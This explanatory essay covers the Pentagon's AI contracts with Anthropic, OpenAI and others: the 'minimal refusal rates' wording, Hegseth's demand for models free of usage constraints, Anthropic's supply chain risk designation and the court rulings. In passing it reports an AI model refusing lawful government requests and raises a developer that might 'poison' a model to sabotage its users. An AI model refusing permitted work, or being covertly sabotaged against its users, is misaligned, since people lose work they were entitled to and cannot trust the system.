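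The case for asking the companies is that nobody else has the information. They can test a model for months before outsiders see it, and they know which failures turned up in training. When CDAO announced the awards, it said these firms "pioneer efforts" to address the technology's risks as well as its benefits. Anthropic said its share of the work includes anticipating hostile uses of AI, according to *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025). Even the break-ins that Khlaaf mentions support this case to some extent, because the public learned of them from the companies.

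It makes sense to require forecasts from the companies because of what they know, but their commercial interest is a good reason for someone else to check the results. In a simple check, the Pentagon could record each forecast, have its own testers or an outside laboratory examine the same model, and see a year later which had been more accurate. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues that oversight has to cover the whole life of a military AI programme, from purchase and training to deployment. It considers the Biden administration's rules on AI risk inadequate, and warned that the Trump administration might weaken them further. Neither the released text, as The Intercept describes it, nor CDAO's announcement mentions any independent check on the companies' forecasts.

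### The amendment of 27 February 2026

Later versions of the agreements added items to the list of what the Pentagon was buying, but the government blacked out the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. According to Biddle, the break with Anthropic came during the negotiation of these amendments, when the company refused to sign a follow-up deal for classified networks without its two prohibitions. Claude was already in use on those networks through Palantir, and the deal would have put that use under a direct agreement with Anthropic.

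OpenAI did sign an amendment, dated 27 February 2026, the day of Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic. It is the only released document on a classified deployment. In March, Tillipman had asked which legal form OpenAI had used, when the company was using the words "agreement", "contract" and "deal" without specifying. The amendment helps answer that question, because the classified deployment appears to have been arranged by amending the 2025 prototype agreement. That would put it outside the ordinary purchasing rules and the Contract Disputes Act.

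One new clause provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military and help government staff install and use the system. OpenAI had already announced "cleared forward-deployed" engineers, but the contract adds that they can work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, service components and theatre components. A combatant command is a headquarters that runs operations in one region or of one type. Central Command, for example, directed the war with Iran. The components are the parts of the force that each armed service contributes and the headquarters within a region. The clause permits OpenAI to send people to the places where officers plan strikes. It doesn't show that the company has sent anyone, and the reported wording does not describe what the engineers may do if they see a use they think OpenAI has forbidden.

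Another new section is titled "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of its text. The title could refer to OpenAI's monitoring of how the Pentagon uses the model, to the Pentagon's supervision of OpenAI's filters and updates, or to a joint arrangement. Biddle notes that none of the released papers for Google or xAI contains such a section. We can conclude little from this, because when he wrote in September the government had not yet produced those companies' agreements for classified networks. It appears to have released nothing more by early December.

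### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

A second article on the same documents, The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, covers an earlier update to OpenAI's agreement, labelled P00003. The update says OpenAI must deliver testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets". It defines Mission Models as models designed for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate page, which both OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version of P00003.

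OpenAI denies that it ever accepted the phrase. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the document looked like an early draft from the Pentagon. "We rejected that language, the department agreed to remove it," he said. The Intercept had asked the Pentagon only for final, signed contracts, not drafts, and none of the pages it received is marked as a draft.

A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon in the lawsuit first confirmed that the document was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer said to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to look into it. Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant to Under Secretary Michael, then told the reporters there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing". He promised to explain how the document had got through the Pentagon's records office and its lawyers, but later stopped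 replying. Days later, the government's lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, without saying when. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI.

Nobody disputes that the Pentagon wanted the wording, since OpenAI itself says the department proposed it. The disagreement is over whether OpenAI signed it. The Pentagon's statement leaves room for an answer that OpenAI's does not, because a contract that the parties replaced on 27 February would no longer be active. OpenAI said "never". The 6 February signature shows that the company agreed to some version of P00003, without showing which text was attached. On balance a records mix-up seems at least as likely as a false denial, because OpenAI made a flat statement that the release of one document could disprove. But it was the government that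 produced the page, confirmed it and then withdrew the confirmation, and neither side has released the version that it calls correct. (The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT, which it disclosed in both pieces.)

The meaning of the phrase is unclear too. Khlaaf told The Intercept that it probably meant "little or no safeguards". It could also describe a model that handles nearly every legitimate military request and refuses only a short list of forbidden ones. When the reporters asked the consumer version of ChatGPT to rank targets for drone strikes, it declined, and no air force would buy a planning tool that did the same. Anthropic advertised Claude Gov as refusing less, and nobody concluded that it had no limits. The released definition fits either reading because it contains no number and no list of what the model should still refuse.

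The amendment of 27 February has a section under the same heading, on the testing and refinement of Mission Models, but this time the government blacked out the whole text. Vincent reported that by September officials were describing early deployments of "military-tuned" models. The officials are evidently getting models adapted to their work, but the public cannot tell how much the models have been changed.

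### What an outsider cannot check

Some of the secrecy is reasonable. A description of what a model must do for a targeting cell could help an enemy, and a company's technical methods have commercial value. These reasons are much weaker for clauses on who may inspect the system's records, how the parties settle disputes, or what happens after a breach.

OpenAI published stronger wording for its limits on surveillance in early March, after a public backlash. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing sources familiar with the deal, that the two sides had agreed on the change but had not formally signed it. The only classified amendment the public has seen is dated a few days before the new wording was published, so it cannot show whether they later signed the change. In September Evans told Biddle that OpenAI's announced restrictions are "reflected in our signed agreement". That may well be true,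 but the public cannot check it.

Other agreements are missing from the released set altogether. It has no classified agreement for Google or xAI, and it does not cover the May 2026 deals with companies outside the original four, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. Information requests cover only records that an agency holds, so they may never reveal a private licence between a developer and Palantir. The same companies also have other military customers. Poulson has written about a contract between OpenAI and US Cyber Command, which directs military operations in computer networks.

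Tillipman asked in March which term prevails if OpenAI's filters block a request that the Pentagon considers lawful. The answer may be in the agreement under "System Oversight", or the two sides may have signed without settling the question.

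## The view that the military should decide within the law

Tillipman asks about a filter that blocks a lawful request. Pentagon leaders think the request should go through, because elected leaders, unlike a software supplier, answer to the public for the use of force. On this view, the law should set the limits, commanders should choose within them, and a company that dislikes the arrangement can decline to sell.

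### The case for leaving the choice to the military

In February 2026, while talks with Anthropic were failing, Under Secretary Michael told reporters that it was "not democratic" for a company to add its own policies to existing laws and regulations. He argued that such decisions belong to the president, Congress and the agencies. "Congress writes bills, the president signs them, agencies write regulations, and people comply," he said, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use*. He cited surveillance law and the Pentagon's own regulations on autonomy as limits that had already gone through the proper process.

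People can hold this view without trusting the current administration. Voters can remove a president or a senator, but not an AI company's chief executive, such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei. If developers may block lawful uses, they could also set limits that civil libertarians would not welcome. For example, a developer whose owner opposed defending a particular ally could prohibit that use in its terms.

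Michael also objected on practical grounds. In the negotiations he put scenarios to Anthropic, such as a drone swarm approaching a base faster than people can react, and by his account the company kept offering exceptions. "Exceptions doesn't work," he said in remarks that SecurityWeek published, because he could not predict every use of AI over the next 20 years. He told Pirate Wires that Anthropic wanted to decide cases outside its terms itself, and that "I can't know every exception for a three-million-person department". This is one side's account of private talks, but the difficulty is real, because a headquarters that meets an unforeseen case during an attack can't wait for a supplier's lawyers to decide whether to allow an exception.

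The wording of usage policies shows why he worried. Anthropic's general policy, as Breaking Defense quoted it, forbids tracking anyone's location without consent, including for "battlefield management applications". Taken literally, that would stop an army from using Claude to find enemy soldiers. By January 2026, Anthropic had given the Pentagon's suppliers much looser terms, so the two sides were not arguing over that rule. But the Pentagon would still have depended on Anthropic's willingness to keep loosening its terms.

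Michael went further in a podcast interview that Fortune (2026) reported, saying a rogue developer could "poison the model" to make it useless to the military. A contract can't prevent such sabotage, because a developer intent on it would also ignore an "any lawful use" clause.

Defenders of this view often compare AI with older equipment such as fighters and missiles, whose manufacturers get no say over whom the air force attacks with them. The comparison works well on the question of authority, but it fits one of Anthropic's two red lines better than the other. Anthropic objects to autonomous weapons partly because it considers Claude too unreliable for them, and aircraft makers give similar warnings when they publish a maximum speed or load. But a pilot who exceeds the maximum in an emergency breaks no contract, whereas the Pentagon would have broken one by using Claude in autonomous weapons.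 The limit on surveillance has no real parallel, because a fighter can't search the purchase records of millions of people.

Some support for the Pentagon's reasoning comes from outside the department. The Internet Governance Project's *What Everyone Is Missing About Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) describes autonomous strike systems in Ukraine that engage targets at three to four times the earlier rate, sometimes without meaningful human oversight. It explains that the military wants no advance restrictions because nobody can predict what future combat will require. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* argues that the Pentagon already has human-oversight and accountability frameworks to guard against catastrophic risks, and that the Trump administration has embraced them.

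Anthropic accepts part of this view. In its public statement on the dispute, it called it "the Department's prerogative to select contractors most aligned with their vision". The company objected to the threats that came with the demand. A buyer's right to choose another supplier does not by itself justify designating the first one a supply chain risk. The appeals court allowed the designation in September, and a bipartisan group of 17 former officials has asked the court to reconsider, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*.

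The Pentagon has not always held this view. In a University of Oxford comment, a researcher pointed out that the Trump administration accepted Anthropic's restrictions when it made the July 2025 award. Hegseth changed the policy six months later.

### What Hegseth ordered in January 2026

The memorandum Hegseth signed on 9 January is addressed to senior leaders, combatant commanders and agency directors (Department of War, 2026). Most of its six pages concern speed. It sets up seven "pace-setting projects", including one on AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it). It also says the Pentagon should have new models running within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a main criterion for choosing suppliers.

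Near the end of the document, under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth wrote that the department must use "models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

A contract clause stops a company from complaining that the Pentagon broke its terms. Tillipman reads the demand for models free of constraints as covering technical safeguards too. On that reading, the department does not want a model that refuses a lawful request because of its maker's safety policy. Michael's public position was softer. "We want guardrails," he said in February, provided the companies tune them for military work. OpenAI's agreement is closer to Michael's position than to a literal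 reading of the memorandum, because it lets the company run its own safety stack.

Hegseth also told Michael to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. The barriers Hegseth listed include authority to operate, "test and evaluation and certification", and contracting. This gives Michael a great deal of influence, because he also negotiates with the AI companies and receives the monthly progress reports on the pace-setting projects.

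Soon after the memorandum, lawyers writing on LexBlog noted that the Pentagon had not released the new contract language. The department does not appear to have published a standard clause since, although the deadline passed in July. It has published language for the other demand in the same paragraph of the memorandum, that models carry no "ideological 'tuning'". *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that on 20 October the official in charge of defence contracting policy sent out templates for buying politically neutral AI. Compliance with the White House's neutrality rules is mandatory, but each part of the department may adapt the wording. An "any lawful use" clause could likewise vary from contract to contract without outsiders knowing.

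### The president's order of June 2026

On 5 June, Trump extended much of this policy to the intelligence agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security. Agencies must now ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

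The order requires agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, including those that are only subcontractors. It therefore also applies to developers that sell through Palantir or a cloud company. An agency can grant itself an exception for up to a year but must report it to the White House.

Trump's memorandum also includes commitments that defenders of the military's position can cite. National security agencies may not use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", to censor speech or to embed ideological bias. Commanders and agency heads "shall remain responsible and accountable" for protecting civil liberties, and agencies must test the systems they adopt. Hegseth had 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group,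 says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. The commitments are of limited use to anyone outside government because the last section states that the memorandum creates no right that a person could enforce in court.

### The civilian clause that dropped the wording

The General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the buying for civilian agencies, tried to adopt the same doctrine and then retreated. In March 2026 it proposed a standard contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft gave the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. It also barred the system from refusing a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", though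 the supplier would not have to retrain the model.

Tillipman's *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer* (2026) criticizes the draft's rule on refusals for not distinguishing between requests that companies block to protect their reputations and requests they block because the model tends to give confident wrong answers. A separate provision required the system's answers to be truthful, so a supplier that removed a filter to comply with the refusal rule might violate that provision. The draft did not settle who would bear the loss if an agency then relied on a false answer. The same problem arises in military work, where a refusal to estimate a bomb's blast radius could be squeamishness or a sensible response to the model's poor arithmetic.

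Industry objected to much of the draft, and the version that GSA published on 17 June contained neither provision. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, found that GSA had made the demand for political neutrality stricter and removed the "any lawful" licence. Under the revision, the government could use a model only for the purposes and scope of work in the contract, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) also explains. In August, Tillipman (2026), in *The Most Important Phrase in GSA's Revised AI Clause Has No Definition*, called the revision "a dramatic improvement" but thought it left important terms about government data undefined.

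According to Will (2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*), GSA issued the clause at the start of October, before formal rulemaking and with some further changes in response to public comments. The clause took effect on 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*).

The June retreat weakens any claim that a government cannot buy AI without a right to every lawful use. It weakens the Pentagon's position less, because a base under attack can't wait a day for someone to sort out an AI system's refusal, as a benefits office can when its chatbot refuses a question.

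### Who checks the military from inside government

If a company gives up its own limits, only the law and the officials who apply it can restrain misuse. Michael's argument therefore depends more on the government's internal checks than Anthropic's does. Since January 2025, the administration has weakened several of the five most important checks.

**Legal review.** The Pentagon's directives require military lawyers to confirm that a new weapon is legal under the laws of war before the department buys or uses it. The reviewers can examine the design, the intended use and the test results. Other military lawyers advise commanders on individual operations, but the commander decides. A language model that sorts reports or ranks possible targets is probably not a "weapon" under these rules, so it may never get a weapons review, even if its answers influence a strike. Because the review requirement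 comes from directives and not from a statute, the memorandum's wording would let the Barrier Removal Board waive it, although no board can waive the laws of war themselves.

Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025 and said he did not want military lawyers to be "roadblocks". That September, the Pentagon authorised up to 600 military lawyers to serve temporarily as immigration judges. Nobody has shown that either step changed a legal opinion on AI, but together they give military lawyers good reason to hesitate before telling a commander no.

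**Operational testing.** Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to evaluate their own weapons. By law the director can see any Pentagon record or data the office needs, and reports to Congress as well as to the secretary. A major weapons programme normally can't move to full production until the director has reported on whether it works in realistic conditions. This gives the office power over a tank or a missile, but much less over a model that a company supplies as a service and replaces every few months, because there is no production decision to delay.

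In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said this would save more than $300 million a year and argued that the office duplicated testing done elsewhere in the department. Seven months later he asked for new models within 30 days of release. An office half its former size would have trouble testing even one large model thoroughly in that time, and the Pentagon now has several suppliers.

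The Pentagon's inspector general investigates waste, abuse and illegality, and has wider access than any other body inside the department. The office can demand Pentagon records and subpoena documents from contractors, so it could in principle obtain the logs that Palantir or a cloud company keeps of how people use a model. It can't order anyone to stop what they are doing. The defense secretary may block an inquiry that involves war plans or intelligence if he judges this necessary for national security, but must then notify Congress.

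Trump dismissed the inspector general, Robert Storch, in January 2025, along with more than a dozen of his counterparts at other agencies. A federal judge later found that the dismissals broke the law because Trump had not given Congress the required notice, but she did not reinstate anyone. In September 2025 Hegseth announced changes to the complaints process and said there would be no more anonymous complaints. That change matters more on a classified network, where an analyst who sees a colleague misuse a model may be the only person able to report it. The inspector general's office still published a critical report in December 2025 on Hegseth's own use of the Signal messaging app, although he had declined to be interviewed.

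Pentagon intelligence units must report "questionable" activities, such as improper collection on Americans, to a senior oversight official in the secretary's office. That official can inspect classified programmes but works for the secretary. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is outside the department. Its members have clearance to examine classified counterterrorism programmes and have published detailed reports on National Security Agency surveillance, but they can only recommend changes. In January 2025 Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, leaving one member and no quorum to open new investigations. Even a full board could not examine every military use of AI, because its remit covers counterterrorism.

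The congressional armed services, intelligence and appropriations committees have the most power. They can hold closed hearings, subpoena witnesses and documents, and refuse to fund a programme. Intelligence agencies must by law keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed". But the committees have few cleared staff with technical training, and the majority party controls the subpoenas. An individual senator can only make requests, as Warren did when she asked for the May contracts. She also demanded hearings on the June memorandum, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

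Congress has at least required the Pentagon to adopt a department-wide policy on AI security and governance. According to GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*, the defence authorisation act for 2026 gives the department 180 days to do so, and the policy must cover a system's whole life.

### Whether the checks are obstacles

Tillipman objects that Hegseth's memorandum treats governance as a barrier to rapid deployment. She told WashingtonExec (2026) that the strategy risks trading oversight for speed. She also worries that safeguards become exceptions when officials must justify them case by case, and that the people who would have to argue for them are leaving. Retirements, buyouts and layoffs have reduced the staff who write and supervise federal contracts. Tillipman also points out that under an "any lawful use" standard the government is "the first and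 often only interpreter in the moment" of what the law allows. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* accuses the Pentagon of a campaign to "eviscerate" the controls that normally govern a new technology.

Hegseth replies in the memorandum that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Alignment here means how closely a model's behaviour matches what people want from it. In a speech that month he said "speed wins; speed dominates", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. If an adversary fields better AI first, American troops may die because of a delay that no inspector general will investigate. Reviewers get the blame when they approve something that fails, but rarely when they delay something that would have worked, so a bureaucracy left to itself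 will tend to be too slow.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) independently supports this argument. It accepts that the strategy carries safety risks, but says the Pentagon has historically failed at adopting technology rather than inventing it. Its components hoard data and repeat one another's approvals, and a secretary who wants change has to force it.

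That is a good argument against a second security review of a system that another agency has already approved. It is a much weaker argument for halving the testing office or making complaints harder to file, because neither the inspector general nor the intelligence overseers decide when a model goes live. Hegseth listed testing among the "blockers", but testing is also how the Pentagon would learn that a model gives commanders bad answers. The department has also been slow to deliver the speed it promised. It set July 2026 as the deadline for the first demonstrations of its pace-setting projects, and War on the Rocks reported that it missed the date and had said nothing about their progress.

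## The view that developers should keep written limits

Anthropic wants the military to have AI as much as Hegseth does. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote of "the existential importance of using AI to defend the United States" and other democracies. By his account, Anthropic was the first leading developer to put its models on classified networks and in the National Laboratories, and to build special versions for national security customers. In the same statement, published on 26 February 2026, he refused Hegseth's terms.

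Anthropic holds that a developer can support the armed forces and still write a short list of forbidden uses into the contract, including some that the law allows. A buyer who dislikes the list can use another supplier. Hegseth decided to do that and also to bar Anthropic from defence work, and two courts have disagreed about whether he could bar the company.

### The two prohibitions and the reasons for them

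Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon's suppliers forbid "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare". In public the company usually speaks of fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's decision. The terms do not prohibit many other uses, including software that proposes targets for an officer to approve. Amodei told Bloomberg in June that Anthropic did not know whether Claude had played any part in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, but that such a use would not have crossed a red line.

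The case against autonomous weapons is mainly about reliability. Language models sometimes give answers their makers did not intend, and the danger grows when a model acts over many steps with little supervision. A strike on the wrong target can't be corrected the way an error in an analyst's report can. Amodei told Michael by email that Claude was not yet dependable enough for autonomous weapons. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he wrote that his proposals came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that he was not second-guessing how the Pentagon runs its operations. That knowledge is a good reason to listen to a developer, which has usually tested its model for longer than any customer has. Figures would strengthen the argument, but Judge Lin cited no error rates. The two sides could have compared results,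 since the Pentagon tests each Claude model before using it.

Anthropic's main argument on surveillance is that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address", as Amodei wrote. An agency that holds millions of people's location and purchase records has never had enough staff to read them all, and a model removes that limit. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. For example, an analyst might ask it to trace a foreign suspect's contacts and find that Claude had built files on dozens of Americans.

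If models become reliable enough, Anthropic will have to drop its objection to autonomous weapons or find another reason for it. But the argument for its prohibition on mass surveillance gets stronger as models improve, because better models make such surveillance easier.

### From the January demand to the March designation

Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from 4 December 2025 until 4 March 2026. Hegseth's January memorandum made the Pentagon's negotiating position department policy while they were still talking. Both sides also argued in public. Amodei published a long essay that month calling for "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies", and reporters quoted Hegseth as saying the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". The emails stayed polite, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

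When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he threatened Anthropic with both a supply chain risk designation and the Defense Production Act. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, attended the meeting, and the government did not dispute her account that Hegseth never called Claude unsafe or insecure. Two days later Amodei wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. He also called the two threats "inherently contradictory", because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential. Those two judgments are compatible, since a military can depend on a supplier it distrusts, and the distrust matters more when it does. But the remedies do conflict, because a designation would remove Claude and the Defense Production Act would force Anthropic to keep supplying it.

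Trump's order of 27 February gave the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on Claude six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help. Hegseth then added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have stopped Amazon from selling Anthropic computing power, because Amazon also sells cloud services to the Pentagon. Several civilian agencies cut off Claude that day, and the Treasury did so the following Monday.

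The paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote his four-page risk memorandum on 2 March, Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The letter was much narrower than Hegseth's post. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei told customers that it covered only their use of Claude "as a direct part of contracts with the Department of War". The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Judge Lin dates that order to 5 March, but Bot Mutiny's summary of the appeals court's opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), gives 6 March.

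Michael's memorandum gave four main reasons:

- Anthropic insisted on terms that restricted the Pentagon more than the law does.
- It had claimed "an approval role in the operational decision chain".
- It had taken the dispute to the press while talks were still going on.
- Its leaders had questioned the use of Claude during active military operations.

Michael later explained two of these to the court. He said "approval role" referred to a meeting on 4 December at which Anthropic's leaders told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to a red line. The questioning, he said, was a remark an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software vendor. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use in question.

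### Two statutes

Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic filed two cases, both on 9 March.

Congress wrote the older statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, because it feared that a global technology industry left Pentagon systems open to attack. The statute defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" might sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it or "otherwise subvert" it. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must consult procurement officials and find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also tell Congress which other measures he considered. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Anthropic challenged the designation under this statute before Judge Lin, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's post.

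The newer statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its definition is similar, but Congress wrote "any person" in place of "an adversary" and "otherwise manipulate" in place of "otherwise subvert". The secretary must normally give a supplier notice and a chance to respond before excluding it, but Hegseth used an exception for urgent national security needs. When Anthropic filed its challenge, Hickey (2026) explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a supplier has 60 days to take its case directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

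### The California ruling

Judge Lin provisionally blocked all three measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. For its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial motive for the government's actions. The government could still defeat the claim by proving that it would have done the same without those statements.

Judge Lin inferred the government's motive from its own statements. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had listed its dealings with the press as a reason to distrust it. The same two prohibitions had been in force for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance and raised no concern about supply chain risk. The government replied that Anthropic's refusal of the contract term would have led to the same result even if the company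 had kept quiet. Lin rejected this, partly because government lawyers had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract allowed, in which case accepting Hegseth's terms would not have prevented that result.

She also held that Anthropic did not fit the statute. In her reading, Congress was concerned with "covert acts or hacks", and openly insisting on a contract term is neither. Hegseth had also skipped steps. The record contained no discussion of less intrusive measures. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. The government conceded that no statute supported the ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic.

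Other parts of the government did not treat Anthropic as dangerous. In April, the company discussed possible work on its new model, Mythos, with senior White House officials, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, was already using it. As Lin pointed out, this is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

Anthropic lost one claim, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin also said that the Pentagon may choose its own AI supplier and end its contracts with Anthropic by ordinary lawful means.

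### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The judges in Washington leaned towards the government from the start, refusing on 8 April to suspend the designation while the case went on. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the military obtains AI during a war. Anthropic had estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. In the order, which The Volokh Conspiracy reproduced, the judges already described Anthropic's refusal as "the impetus" for Hegseth's decision.

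At the hearing on 19 May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" and Judge Gregory Katsas, like Rao a Trump appointee, worried that the model was "still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, whom the first President Bush appointed, harshly criticized Hegseth's decision. The Pentagon reconsidered the designation and confirmed it on 3 June. Anthropic then filed a second petition (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). The court joined the two petitions.

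Katsas wrote the opinion of 25 September, and Rao joined it. The main legal question was whether a supplier can be a supply chain risk without meaning any harm. Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile states and other bad actors in mind. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority found that neither "manipulate" nor "deny" requires a bad motive. To "manipulate" a system can mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" it, and to "deny" can mean "to decline to grant or allow". The judges therefore looked at "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On this reading, a company that builds limits into a model, or insists on them by contract, can meet the definition even if it is open about them and means well.

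The majority then found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the facts. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges cited restrictions trained into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation overseas. Both points are hard to reconcile with the California record, in which the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention came from the commercial Claude and Amodei had approved the overseas use. The majority did not need to settle every such point, because it asked only whether the Pentagon's judgement was reasonable. Katsas wrote that it is "the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks.

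Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. She thought Congress was targeting "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". The text gives each side some support. "Otherwise manipulate" ends a list that starts with sabotage, and lawyers usually read a general phrase in light of the specific ones before it, which supports Henderson's reading. But Congress put "maliciously" before only one item in that list, and it replaced "adversary", a word on which part of Lin's reasoning depends, with "any person".

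The different wording cannot fully explain why the courts disagreed. On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a term the Pentagon considered essential, and not because the company supports regulating AI. Lin found that the Pentagon had acted because of public criticism. Michael's memorandum gives both reasons, so each court could find support in it. But Lin was also judging Trump's and Hegseth's posts, while the judges in Washington were reviewing only the formal exclusion. On fair procedure, the majority found it sufficient that Anthropic received prompt notice and could contest the decision afterwards, whereas Lin required notice beforehand because she saw no emergency.

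### What remains in force

Lin's ruling bars the agencies that she found had acted unlawfully from cutting off Claude based on Trump's order. It also allows defence contractors to do business with Anthropic that is unrelated to the military. The exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld still applies to the Pentagon's own systems and, as MeriTalk explained in April, to contractors' use of Claude on defence contracts.

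The government had appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California, but the two sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Anthropic's request for a rehearing by the full D.C. Circuit was still pending on 20 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the panel had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required. Morse predicted a rehearing because the court had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

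### Whether a written limit is a veto

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Thayer (2026) put the objection more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, and that national security should not end judicial review. But he thought Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when a supplier they depend on "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

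Anthropic replies that both sides know a contract term before they sign, and that the term limits what the buyer has bought without giving the seller a say in any particular operation. Amodei wrote that the company had never objected to a particular operation or tried to restrict Claude "in an ad hoc manner", and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational role beyond its usage policy.

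Michael's account of the December meeting, if accurate, weakens this reply. A company that grants exceptions by telephone during an attack has something close to a veto. Anthropic may have offered exceptions to be flexible. A fixed prohibition would have been harder for the Pentagon to accept, but easier to defend on democratic grounds, because nobody at the company would be making decisions during a battle.

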